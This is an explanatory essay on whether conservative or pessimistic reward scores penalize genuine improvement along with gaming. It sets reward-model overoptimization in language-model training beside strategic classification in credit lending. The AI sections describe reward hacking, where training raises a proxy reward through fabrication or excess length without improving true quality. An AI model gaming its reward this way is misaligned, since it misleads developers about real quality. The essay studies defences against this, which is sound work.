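# Do conservative rewards penalize genuine improvement along with gaming?

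## Why scores are made conservative, and what that might cost

A score often stands in for a quality that is hard to observe directly. A bank can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it uses a credit score. An AI developer can't have people grade every answer a language model might give, so it trains a second model, called a reward model, to grade them. Once the score has consequences, applicants adapt to it, and training adapts the language model to it. Some of these changes raise the score without improving the quality. A common defence is to make the score conservative, either by setting a higher bar for accepting a result or by marking down results that look doubtful. But some results that look doubtful are good. Can a conservative score discourage gaming without also penalizing genuine improvement?

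In the United States, companies sell a service called piggybacking. According to the Federal Reserve, the company charges a fee to find an account holder who will add the customer to a credit account as an authorized user. The customer gets no card or account number, but the account's history can raise their credit score just before they apply for a loan. Families do something similar for free. A study reported by Money found that borrowers whose scores were helped by a relative's history later fell at least 90 days behind on payments more often than borrowers who started from the same score without such help.

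The lender can respond by raising its cut-off. On a 0-to-100 version of FICO scores, the widely used American credit scores, 58 is a typical cut-off for prime-rate loans. Suppose the lender raises it to 65. It now turns away people who padded an honest 55 into a 60, but also people with an honest 60 who would have repaid, unless they can raise their scores by five points. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) note that creditworthy people already pad their scores, for instance by opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period. They prove that, under broad conditions, when a lender gains accuracy by making its rule stricter, the expected burden on qualified applicants rises.

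A developer might have five reward models grade the same answer and find that four score it high and one scores it low. The developer can treat the disagreement as a warning and lower the reward. This helps if the answer is a fluent fabrication that the four models overrated. But if the answer is unusually good and of a kind that the fifth model's training never covered, the lower reward pushes the language model away from it.

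In both cases, the *true reward* is the quality the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the measurable score used in its place. *Gaming* means raising the proxy without raising the true reward; researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system does it. A *genuine improvement* raises the true reward, whether or not it also raises the proxy. A *conservative* or *pessimistic* reward is a proxy that the designer has lowered where the scorer is uncertain. The lender's higher cut-off is less targeted because it applies to every applicant. Loan applicants bear the added fees and effort, while in AI training the finished model may be worse than it could have been.

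### How a reward model learns, and how training uses it

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source, and the user prefers that answer. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects such choices to hidden rewards:

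P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance of being chosen. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. The comparisons also constrain the rewards only for the kinds of answers they contain, and the reward model extrapolates to all other kinds.

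Developers then use the reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats. With either method, searching harder produces stranger answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) explain in *From Curiosity to Caution* that as n grows, best-of-n picks more answers from outside the reward model's training distribution, where a high score may rest on a spurious correlation.

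Researchers measure how far the search has gone by the *KL divergence* between the new distribution of answers and the starting one. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand.

### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the historical starting point for measuring the damage. Drawing a smooth curve takes many quality judgments, and human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This held-out "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized a language model against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

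The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while and then fell. Training past that turning point is *overoptimization*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is much more convincing than fitting a formula to data already seen. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a gentler decline.

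Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to the reward model failing on unfamiliar outputs. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization keeps lengthening answers well past the point where length helps. Independent, well-behaved random error in the proxy wouldn't explain the decline. Picking the highest scores would then mean picking partly for luck, so true quality would rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues' diagnosis is the main reason for being cautious about unfamiliar outputs in particular.

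The gold model is only a model. The experiment does not capture any gap between the labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that one reward model's errors may correlate with another's in ways that human judgments would not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since developed a theory of the curve that includes the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, they prove in a simplified setting that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). More data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41%. The KL budget should grow in step with log M, because a smaller budget leaves improvement unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between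 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

In those experiments the gold model shows where the peak is. A developer in practice has no gold model and has to guess, and can guess wrong in either direction. *Underoptimization* is the opposite failure to overoptimization: ending with less true reward than the same proxy and data could have yielded. It is much harder to notice. An overoptimized model gets visibly worse, whereas an underoptimized one gives a smooth curve that never turns down, and that looks like success. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, describe how it can come about: too much pessimism underestimates good policies, and training then excludes them. (A policy, in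 this literature, is a language model considered as a rule for producing answers.)

### Three ways to combine several scores

A single reward model gives a number and no hint of how far to trust it. One remedy is a *reward-model ensemble*, several reward models that score the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning k scores R₁ … R_k into one reward:

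- *Mean*: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- *Worst-case*: the minimum of R₁ … R_k
- *Uncertainty-weighted*: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement costs. The mean is not conservative, because one badly mistaken member can pull it up. Some invented scores show how the rules come apart, with λ at 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
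|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Conservative rules are meant for cases like Answer B, and both rules place it below A. But every reward model rates Answer C at least as highly as A, and one rates it far higher. The worst-case rule gives C no credit for this. The uncertainty-weighted rule penalizes C for it, because a surprisingly high score adds to the variance just as a surprisingly low one does. If C is a real advance that only one reward model in five can recognise, the uncertainty-weighted rule is penalizing an answer it should reward.

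*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one expression, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over the rewards that are possible given the scorer's uncertainty. The expression imagines an adversary who can shift belief towards low rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so, with β setting the penalty's strength. When β is infinite, the adversary does nothing and the expression becomes the mean. As β approaches zero, it becomes the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Choosing a rule therefore means making an assumption about how the reward model errs. The paper also points out that the variance rule can give a value below the lowest score in the ensemble, as it does for C, and that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores could justify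 this.

None of these formulas contains the true reward. They use the spread of the scores, so they help only as far as that spread tracks real uncertainty, and it may not. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%. Coste and colleagues also trained their ensemble members on the same data and varied only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. If the data leads all five members to make the same mistake, that mistake doesn't add to the spread.

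### The KL penalty, a cruder form of caution

Most training with reinforcement learning already includes some caution of another kind. The developer subtracts a *KL penalty* from the reward of each answer:

reward − β log(current probability of the answer / its starting probability)

An answer that the language model now gives ten times as often as at the start loses about 2.3β from its score, where β is a separate setting from Gao's constant. The penalty depends only on how far the probability has moved, not on whether the reward model can judge that kind of answer reliably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats KL distance as the core control and notes that many other restraints appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

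In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance, though they thought this result might be sensitive to their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone eliminated overoptimization only when it was 20 times larger than the one they paired with a conservative ensemble, and that a penalty this large reduced performance considerably.

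Xu and colleagues tested whether distance from the starting point goes along with low quality on a summarization task, where another language model judged each summary against a human-written one. They fine-tuned a reward model to give low scores to the answers that best-of-n would pick based on its scores, while still fitting the preference data. Then they ran PPO with and without the KL penalty.

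| Reward used in training | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty was disastrous with the ordinary proxy but helped with the pessimistic reward, where the better policy ended up about ten times as far from the starting policy. So a policy can move far from its start and still be good, and a KL penalty strong enough to stop the bad policy would have stopped this one too. However, the gain was small. The distant policy won 40.8% of its comparisons, against 40.2% for the ordinary proxy with its ordinary penalty, which is hardly enough to justify abandoning the standard method.

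### Familiar or unfamiliar, good or bad

The complaint about crude caution is sharpest in Yu and colleagues. Restraints that keep the whole distribution of answers near its starting point, they argue, penalize all unfamiliar answers equally and so block some that are genuinely better. They were introducing a rival method, which lowers each answer's reward separately according to how atypical it is, and that measures unfamiliarity as well. Their argument does suggest the right way to sort outputs:

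| | Good (high true reward) | Bad (low true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** to the reward model | Scores well; little or no deduction | Usually scores badly without any deduction |
| **Unfamiliar** to the reward model | Genuine improvement that a deduction can block | Reward hacking that a deduction can stop |

Most of the dispute concerns the bottom row, the unfamiliar outputs. A conservative reward distinguishes improvement from gaming only if it lowers the scores of bad unfamiliar outputs more than those of good ones. If it lowers both equally, it penalizes novelty regardless of quality. It can also fail in the top row, because a fault that annotators happened to like, such as padding an answer with extra words, can be so familiar that a deduction for uncertainty doesn't penalize it.

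Penalizing unfamiliar answers can raise average quality even when it blocks good answers along with bad ones. Suppose a proxy reward with no penalty would select 100 unfamiliar answers, of which 90 are worthless (true reward 0) and 10 are excellent (true reward 10), while a safe, familiar answer worth 5 is available each time. The average true reward is 1. A penalty that blocks all 100 unfamiliar answers raises the average to 5, and one that blocks only the 90 bad ones raises it to 5.5. Both are large improvements, so someone looking only at average quality could miss that the first penalty blocked every excellent answer.

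That arithmetic limits what each kind of evidence can settle. Proofs can establish exactly when a stricter rule harms qualified applicants or a pessimistic reward keeps an improvement, but only for the applicants, costs and data that their assumptions describe. Training experiments that use a gold model or an answer key as the judge measure the net effect of conservatism on quality, which combines the two cells of the bottom row. Separating those cells requires inspecting the outputs that the deduction removed.

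## Proofs about strict classifiers when applicants can only game

A lender that raises its cut-off to guard against padded scores is doing *strategic classification*, which means sorting people by a rule they know and can respond to by changing their features. Milli and colleagues proved their result about stricter lenders in a simple model, and how widely it applies depends on their assumptions about people and costs.

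### The model

Each person has features x, such as income, debts and number of open accounts, and a label y, which is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not. People with label 1 are the qualified ones. The institution announces a classifier f, a rule that accepts or refuses people on their features alone. A person may then change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1, so the person picks the x′ that maximizes

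f(x′) − c(x, x′)

This choice is the person's *best response*. Anyone the rule already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else who can get accepted at a cost of at most 1 makes the least costly change that works, and the rest change nothing and stay rejected. The *institutional utility* is the rule's accuracy after these responses, meaning the probability that its decision matches the label.

*Social burden* measures the other side. For each qualified person, take the lowest cost at which they could get in, whether or not they would pay it, and average:

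burden(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1 ]

The cost of changing features depends on their *outcome likelihood*, which is the share of people naturally having those features who would repay. Milli and colleagues call a cost *outcome-monotonic* if moving to an equal or lower likelihood is free, while moving to a higher one costs more the higher the target and the lower the starting point. The idea is that going bankrupt is easier than paying back loans.

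Nothing an applicant does in this model changes y. Someone who pads their application to reach features that usually go with a 70% chance of repayment is no more likely to repay than before. Every change an applicant makes to their features is therefore gaming, even when a qualified applicant does it to get a decision they already deserve.

### From any rule to a single cut-off

Any rule, however complicated, accepts the same people at the same cost to them as the simple rule "accept everyone with likelihood τ or more", where τ is the lowest likelihood among the features the original rule accepts. People above τ can get in at no cost, because moving down costs nothing. People below τ incur a cost, which is lowest if they aim for τ. Accepting people between 0.5 and 0.6 but refusing those between 0.6 and 0.7 would therefore achieve nothing, since a person at 0.65 could make their application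 look slightly worse at no cost.

That leaves only the choice of τ. If nobody games, and a bad loan counts as much as a missed good one, the best cut-off is 0.5, because applicants above it are more likely to repay than default. With gaming, a cut-off of τ lets in everyone who can reach τ, including by gaming. Raising the cut-off improves accuracy as long as the weakest person accepted has a true likelihood below 0.5, because it removes people who are more likely to default than repay. After that, it removes people who are more likely to repay, and accuracy falls. Accuracy therefore has a single peak, at the highest cut-off that a person with likelihood 0.5 can reach by gaming.

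Burden never falls as the cut-off τ rises, because a higher cut-off leaves fewer acceptable sets of features to choose from, and the easiest of these to reach can't be easier than before. If two cut-offs differ in accuracy, some qualified people get in under the lower one but not the higher one, so the higher one has a strictly greater burden.

Milli and colleagues call the peak the *Stackelberg* cut-off, after an economic model in which a leader commits first, anticipating how others will respond. The sensible choices run from the naive cut-off of 0.5 up to this peak. They write in their abstract that any increase in institutional utility brings an increase in burden, but their theorem covers only gains over the naive rule. An institution whose cut-off is above the peak can raise accuracy and reduce burden by lowering it.

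### A worked example

Suppose likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raising one's likelihood costs 5 per unit. Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody raises their likelihood by more than 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 then accepts everyone who starts at 0.3 or above. The Stackelberg cut-off is 0.7, which a person at 0.5 can just reach. For a cut-off τ between 0.2 and 1, accuracy is 0.75 − (τ − 0.7)² and burden is 5τ³/3.

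| Cut-off | Accuracy | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people refused | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (naive) | 71% | 49% | 9% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 36% | 16% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 (Stackelberg) | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 16% | 36% | 0.85 |

Two applicants who would both repay have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The first used to get in without gaming and now has to spend 0.5 on gaming. The second used to get in by spending 0.5, but would now have to spend 1.5 and gives up.

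Raising the cut-off doesn't reduce gaming in this example. Under either rule, a fifth of all applicants pad their features, and they spend the same total doing so. The higher cut-off only changes who pads, from people between 0.3 and 0.5, of whom 40% would repay, to people between 0.5 and 0.7, of whom 60% would. With the higher cut-off, the lender accepts exactly the people it would have accepted if gaming were impossible, but a fifth of applicants have to pad their features to stand out from the people below them.

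The last steps towards peak accuracy also add a lot of burden for little gain. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 gains three of the four available points of accuracy, with about 40% of the burden added by going all the way to the peak. A cut-off of 0.8 is as accurate as 0.6 but more than twice as burdensome.

Most of the burden in the table is money that nobody spends. At the 0.7 cut-off, about four-fifths of the 0.57 comes from qualified people below 0.5, who would have to spend more to get in than acceptance is worth. Milli and colleagues discuss the obvious alternative measure, the average net benefit of qualified people after they respond. In the example, this falls from 0.84 to 0.64 as the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the conclusion still holds. They prefer burden because they doubt that people respond optimally, and burden makes sense even if people don't. They also consider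 averaging over everyone, qualified or not. The trade-off with accuracy holds for that measure too, but they leave out unqualified people because a loan can harm a borrower who then defaults.

Choosing a cut-off between the naive and Stackelberg ones requires judging whose losses matter. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organization that uses a classifier to direct help after a disaster. The qualified people are those in need, who may find it very hard to change how they look to the classifier, so a strict cut-off is cruel. But a lax one sends scarce supplies to people who gamed the classifier.

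### When two groups face the same cut-off

Milli and colleagues define the *social gap* as the burden on qualified people in a disadvantaged group minus that on qualified people in an advantaged group. They prove that raising the cut-off widens this gap in two situations.

In one case, the groups face the same costs but the features make qualified members of one group look worse. Suppose an employer treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Careful non-native speakers make such errors too, so they start with a lower likelihood than equally careful native speakers. If, for every likelihood level, a larger share of qualified members falls below that level in the disadvantaged group than in the other group, the gap is positive and rises with the cut-off. The proof also requires a condition on costs that linear costs satisfy.

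In the other situation, qualified people in both groups have the same features, but any change costs one group κ times as much as the other, with κ above 1. The gap is then (κ − 1) times the advantaged group's burden, so it rises whenever that burden does. If a second group in the worked example had a cost of 10 per unit instead of 5, the gap would be 0.21 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.57 at 0.7.

Whether the gap widens depends more on the choice of measure than the basic trade-off does. Milli and colleagues note that if net benefit replaces burden, the disadvantaged group still never does better than the other group, but the gap need not widen as the cut-off rises. When the cut-off is so high that hardly anyone in either group finds it worth meeting, both groups get little net benefit and the difference between them can shrink.

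*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed cut-offs also inherently violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. In the example, with the cut-off at 0.7, a person at 0.51 spends 0.95 to get in, while a person at 0.49 stays out.

### What the credit data establish

Milli and colleagues illustrated the theorems with 301,536 FICO scores on the 0-to-100 scale. They counted a borrower as defaulting after falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. In these data, the likelihood of repayment rises steadily with the score, so a cut-off on the score works like a cut-off on the likelihood of repayment. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and the share below any given score was at least as large for Black borrowers as for white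 borrowers.

The researchers assumed that each point of increase cost every borrower a fixed amount α and, in a further illustration, that it cost Black borrowers more. They had no record of who tried to raise a score or what anyone spent doing so. With the same linear cost for everyone, the gap at any cut-off is α times the accumulated difference between the two groups' score distributions, so it has to rise wherever those distributions differ. The resulting curves show that a real population meets the theorem's condition about features, but they don't measure a burden that anyone bore.

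The same scores also cast doubt on the model of behaviour. If everyone made a best response to a known cut-off, scores would pile up exactly at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that the distribution of FICO scores looks continuous, although lenders commonly used 620 on the original 300-to-850 scale as the cut-off for prime-rate loans. This shows that borrowers weren't all gaming one cut-off perfectly, but they may still have been gaming, because lenders use different cut-offs and look at more than the score, which would blur any pile-up.

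New York's high-school exit exams are an example of near-perfect gaming. The number of scores jumped at the pass marks when teachers could raise their own students' results to a pass, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms largely ended the practice. Students still wanted to pass, but they couldn't control their marks as precisely as teachers had.

A field experiment in Kenya, which Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite, observed individual responses directly. Researchers built an app that imitated digital lending and paid participants if its rule predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who could see the rule's weights mostly changed their behaviour in the direction the rule rewarded, but by widely varying amounts. Those who could not see the weights often moved in the opposite direction.

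An institution that expects perfect gaming will set its bar too high if people game imperfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a single score and a broad class of behaviour, requiring only that people never put more into gaming than acceptance is worth to them, and that lowering the bar never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Under mild further conditions, assuming perfect best responses produces the highest optimal cut-off in the whole class, and therefore the highest burden. In the worked example, a lender that sets the cut-off at 0.7 when nobody pads gets 71% of decisions right, against 75% if it had stayed at 0.5, and refuses 49% of qualified people.

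Imperfect gaming also weakens Milli and colleagues' suggestion to consider *Nash* cut-offs, which the institution would have no reason to change after seeing how people had responded. In the worked example these run from 0.6 to 0.7, so the institution could choose a gentler rule and still be at an equilibrium. But Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable cut-offs, a closely related idea, do not exist if any fraction of people, however small, never responds. Everyone who games has moved out of the range just below the cut-off, and the few who remain there include people worth accepting. The institution lowers the cut-off to admit them, the others adjust, and the institution raises it again. Repeated retraining therefore swings between lenient and strict rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues' remedy is to model people as aiming at a slightly wrong version of the rule, which restores stable cut-offs.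 In their simulations, the best cut-off and the burden both fall as people's aim gets noisier.

### Ways to lower the burden

The theorem rules out any rule that is both more accurate than the naive one and less burdensome. This result depends on the reduction to a single cut-off, which assumes that people can switch, without effort or expense, between sets of features that have the same likelihood. A real borrower would have to be able to swap a long work history and heavy debts for a short work history and light debts this easily. If such switches take effort or money, two equally accurate rules can differ in how hard they are for deserving applicants to meet, and an institution can look for the easier one.

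Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, did this by adding the total burden on qualified people, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the error that training minimizes. They tested the method on records of credit-card spending and default. A small weight cut the burden substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, while larger weights began to reduce accuracy in exchange for a lower burden. The records were real, but the researchers simulated the gaming by changing each cardholder's features according to the best-response formula. The result therefore shows that less burdensome rules can exist when sideways moves cost something, but not how actual cardholders would behave.

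Other researchers have tried to reduce the gap in burden between groups. In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis (2022) tested every pair of whole-number cut-offs from 1 to 100 on FICO data, with one cut-off for Black borrowers and one for white borrowers. They found that equal acceptance rates do not close the gap. Among pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, it ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them, because burden depends on how far below the cut-off the refused applicants are, which acceptance rates don't capture. When they limited the burden gap directly, the best pair brought it to about zero with 86% accuracy, compared with 88% for the best pair overall. These accuracies appear to be based on the recorded scores, assuming nobody changes theirs. Keswani and Celis warn that making changes easier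 could lead to more gaming, so the loss of accuracy may be more than two points.

Closing a gap between groups can also mean making the better-off group worse off. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, therefore tried to lower the burden for every group. Their method trains a classifier, calculates how much effort each qualified person would need to be accepted, and retrains with extra weight on the people who would need the most. It does not require data on race or gender. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of income records, it cut the burden on the worst-off racial group by about a third, from 4.56 to 3.01 under one way of calculating the easiest change that would get a person accepted, while accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. Putting too much weight on high-burden people reduced accuracy.

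This result doesn't test the trade-off, although it appears to escape it. The original classifier accepted only 27% of qualified people in the racial group it served worst, and the new one accepted 52%. Much of the burden disappeared because the new classifier rejected fewer qualified people. The researchers also measured accuracy on people who had not changed their features, whereas the theorem concerns accuracy after gaming. A lender that adopted the method would still need to find out how many unqualified people the easier rule let in.

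A more direct challenge comes from hiding part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, describe a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both don't need to prepare further, but a candidate who is good at only one has to prepare for the other and may decide it isn't worth the effort. In their model, the institution publishes a set of possible classifiers and privately picks one. They assume that people are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every classifier in the set.

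On artificial data with two features, the best fully public rule that Hikri and Rosenfeld's training found was 88.4% accurate. With three possible classifiers, accuracy reached 99.2% and the burden was lower. The rule in use was the naive one, and the two decoys deterred unqualified people from moving, so the institution did not need a stricter bar that would also have hurt qualified people. Hikri and Rosenfeld then trained classifiers on employment records from Alabama, again with simulated gaming. Burden was highest among models of middling accuracy and consistently lower among the most accurate ones, the reverse of what one would expect from the single-cut-off theorem.

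Their own mathematics shows why the theorem still holds within its limits. If the institution hides only the height of the cut-off and publishes how it weighs each feature, the effect is the same as making the features harder to change, and the best attainable accuracy does not improve. The gain in accuracy comes from having several features and keeping people unsure which ones will count. Adding a decoy to a fixed set of classifiers never lowers the burden, since people then have more conditions to satisfy. The burden falls only if the decoys allow the institution to use a different, more lenient set.

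The assumption that applicants are cautious is weak. An applicant willing to gamble might prepare for only one of the possible interviews. In the Kenyan experiment, people who couldn't see the rule made risky changes, often to the wrong things. Qualified applicants could likewise spend money on changes that don't help them.

All of these methods keep the label fixed, so any effort a qualified person spends is wasted. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this burden might be acceptable if the rule also led unqualified people to become qualified.

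## Proofs about classifiers when applicants can also improve

A borrower who pays off an expensive card debt or takes a money-management class may improve both their score and their chance of repaying. The proofs about strict cut-offs leave this out. Including it changes how much a strict rule achieves, but doesn't always change which rule is best.

### The lending example with real improvement

The lender is the same as before, with applicants' likelihoods of repaying spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody willing to move up by more than 0.2. The only difference is that an applicant who moves from 0.55 to 0.7 now actually has a 70% chance of repaying.

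With a cut-off of τ, the lender has probability τ of being right about an applicant who moved. For someone it accepts without a move, that probability is their likelihood l, and for someone it refuses, it is 1 − l. For a cut-off between 0.2 and 1, this gives an overall accuracy of 0.77 − (τ − 0.7)², compared with 0.75 − (τ − 0.7)² when the moves were padding.

| Cut-off | Accuracy, moves are gaming | Accuracy, moves are genuine | Movers who repay, gaming | Movers who repay, genuine |
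|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 73% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 76% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 77% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 76% | 70% | 80% |

Wherever the cut-off is, a fifth of applicants move and their chance of repaying rises by 0.1 on average, so the whole curve rises by two points and the best cut-off is still 0.7. A lender looking at its scores would see the same cluster of applicants at 0.7 in both cases and choose the same rule. It could not tell which case it was in until the loans came due.

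Genuine improvement doesn't remove the burden on people who were already going to repay. Of every ten applicants who work their way up to 0.7, about six would have repaid anyway, one repays because of the effort, and three default.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study this kind of model, in which people who change their features take on the repayment odds that go with the new features. For a single feature, they place the best cut-off between the naive one and the one that is best against pure gaming. In the example, the best cut-off is at the top of that range. The ordering must depend on how applicants are spread out, though, because having many capable applicants just below the cut-off is a reason to raise it further. If nearly everyone started at 0.65, a cut-off of 0.84 would draw them all up to 0.84, and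 the lender would be right far more often than with 0.7.

Shrivastava and colleagues also find that a rule designed against gaming is a better substitute for the ideal rule than the naive rule is, which helps a lender that can't yet measure how people change. In the example, the rule designed against gaming gets 77% and the naive rule gets 73%. Such a rule can therefore be the right choice even if the lender's reason for using it is mistaken.

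### Making study pay better than cheating

In the lending example, applicants can only game or only improve at any one time. Real applicants choose between the two, and a designer would like them to choose improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can get them to do so.

In the model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features at its own rate, with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and turns the features into a score. The person picks the division of effort that gets the highest score.

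Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. For either piece of work taken alone, studying is the slower way to gain points. But to match an hour of studying on both, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 80 minutes in all. A teacher can therefore get the student to spend the whole budget on studying. The general condition for this class is

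(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the sum would be 2/3, and the student could replace every hour of study with 40 minutes of dishonest work and get the same marks. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study.

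Meeting the condition guarantees only that some grading scheme works. Suppose points add up in proportion to effort and the test counts for a share w of the grade. An hour of studying then earns 2 points, an hour of cheating 3w and an hour of copying 3(1 − w), so studying earns the most only if w is between one-third and two-thirds. If a teacher made the test count for 80%, students would cheat, because cheating would earn 2.4 points an hour.

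Raising the pass mark on the test doesn't change whether the student cheats or studies, but adding a second measure does. If the student has to reach the pass mark on the test alone, cheating gets there sooner, whether the mark is 50 or 80. Studying gets there sooner if the student has to reach the same mark on both pieces of work, whatever that mark is.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general version with a quantity they call *substitutability*. For an action the evaluator wants, it is the smallest total effort, spread over any actions, that does as well on every feature as one unit of effort on the desired action. It can't exceed 1, because the action can substitute for itself. If it is below 1, a person who did any of the desired action could switch to the substitute and use the leftover effort to raise the score further, so nobody does the desired action. If it equals 1, some weighted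 sum of the features makes the desired action optimal. The proof that such weights exist uses linear programming duality, which derives them from the absence of a substitute that takes less effort. An analogous test covers combinations of actions, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights when they exist. The result also means that a designer gains nothing from a more complicated scoring formula, because a weighted sum can induce any division of effort that such a formula can.

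The classroom example is simplified, but its structure is common. On a restaurant review site, an owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in. Each trick raises one measure, while better food raises both. However, the theorem assumes that the evaluator knows in advance how every action affects every feature and which actions are worth encouraging. A teacher usually knows that studying leads to learning, but a lender that finds a new pattern in its data may not know whether encouraging applicants to match it would do any good.

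### Why the designer has to know causes

Suppose a software company notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects, and starts to favour applicants who do. Applicants who respond by contributing more will become better engineers if contributing teaches engineering, but not if it is just something good engineers tend to do. Both explanations can fit the same records equally well. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), which gives this example, defines the improvement a rule causes as the average change in true quality that results from people's responses to it. The rule rewards improvement if this average is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

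They then prove that any method for reliably designing rules that reward improvement can also be used to work out causes. Such a method takes data and a description of how hard each change is for people, and either returns a rule that brings about improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose a researcher knows that two variables A and B are directly linked but not which one affects the other. The researcher specifies that B is the quality to improve and that people can change only A. If the method returns a rule, changing A must be able to raise B, so A affects B. If it reports that no rule exists, B affects A. Each link in a causal diagram takes one use of the method.

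Experiments can settle the direction of such causal links, but records of what people did can't in general. A method for designing good incentives must therefore get causal knowledge from somewhere, whether or not its designers call it that.

The proof's one assumption is that every true cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a broad family of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail when a cause makes its effect more variable without changing its average.

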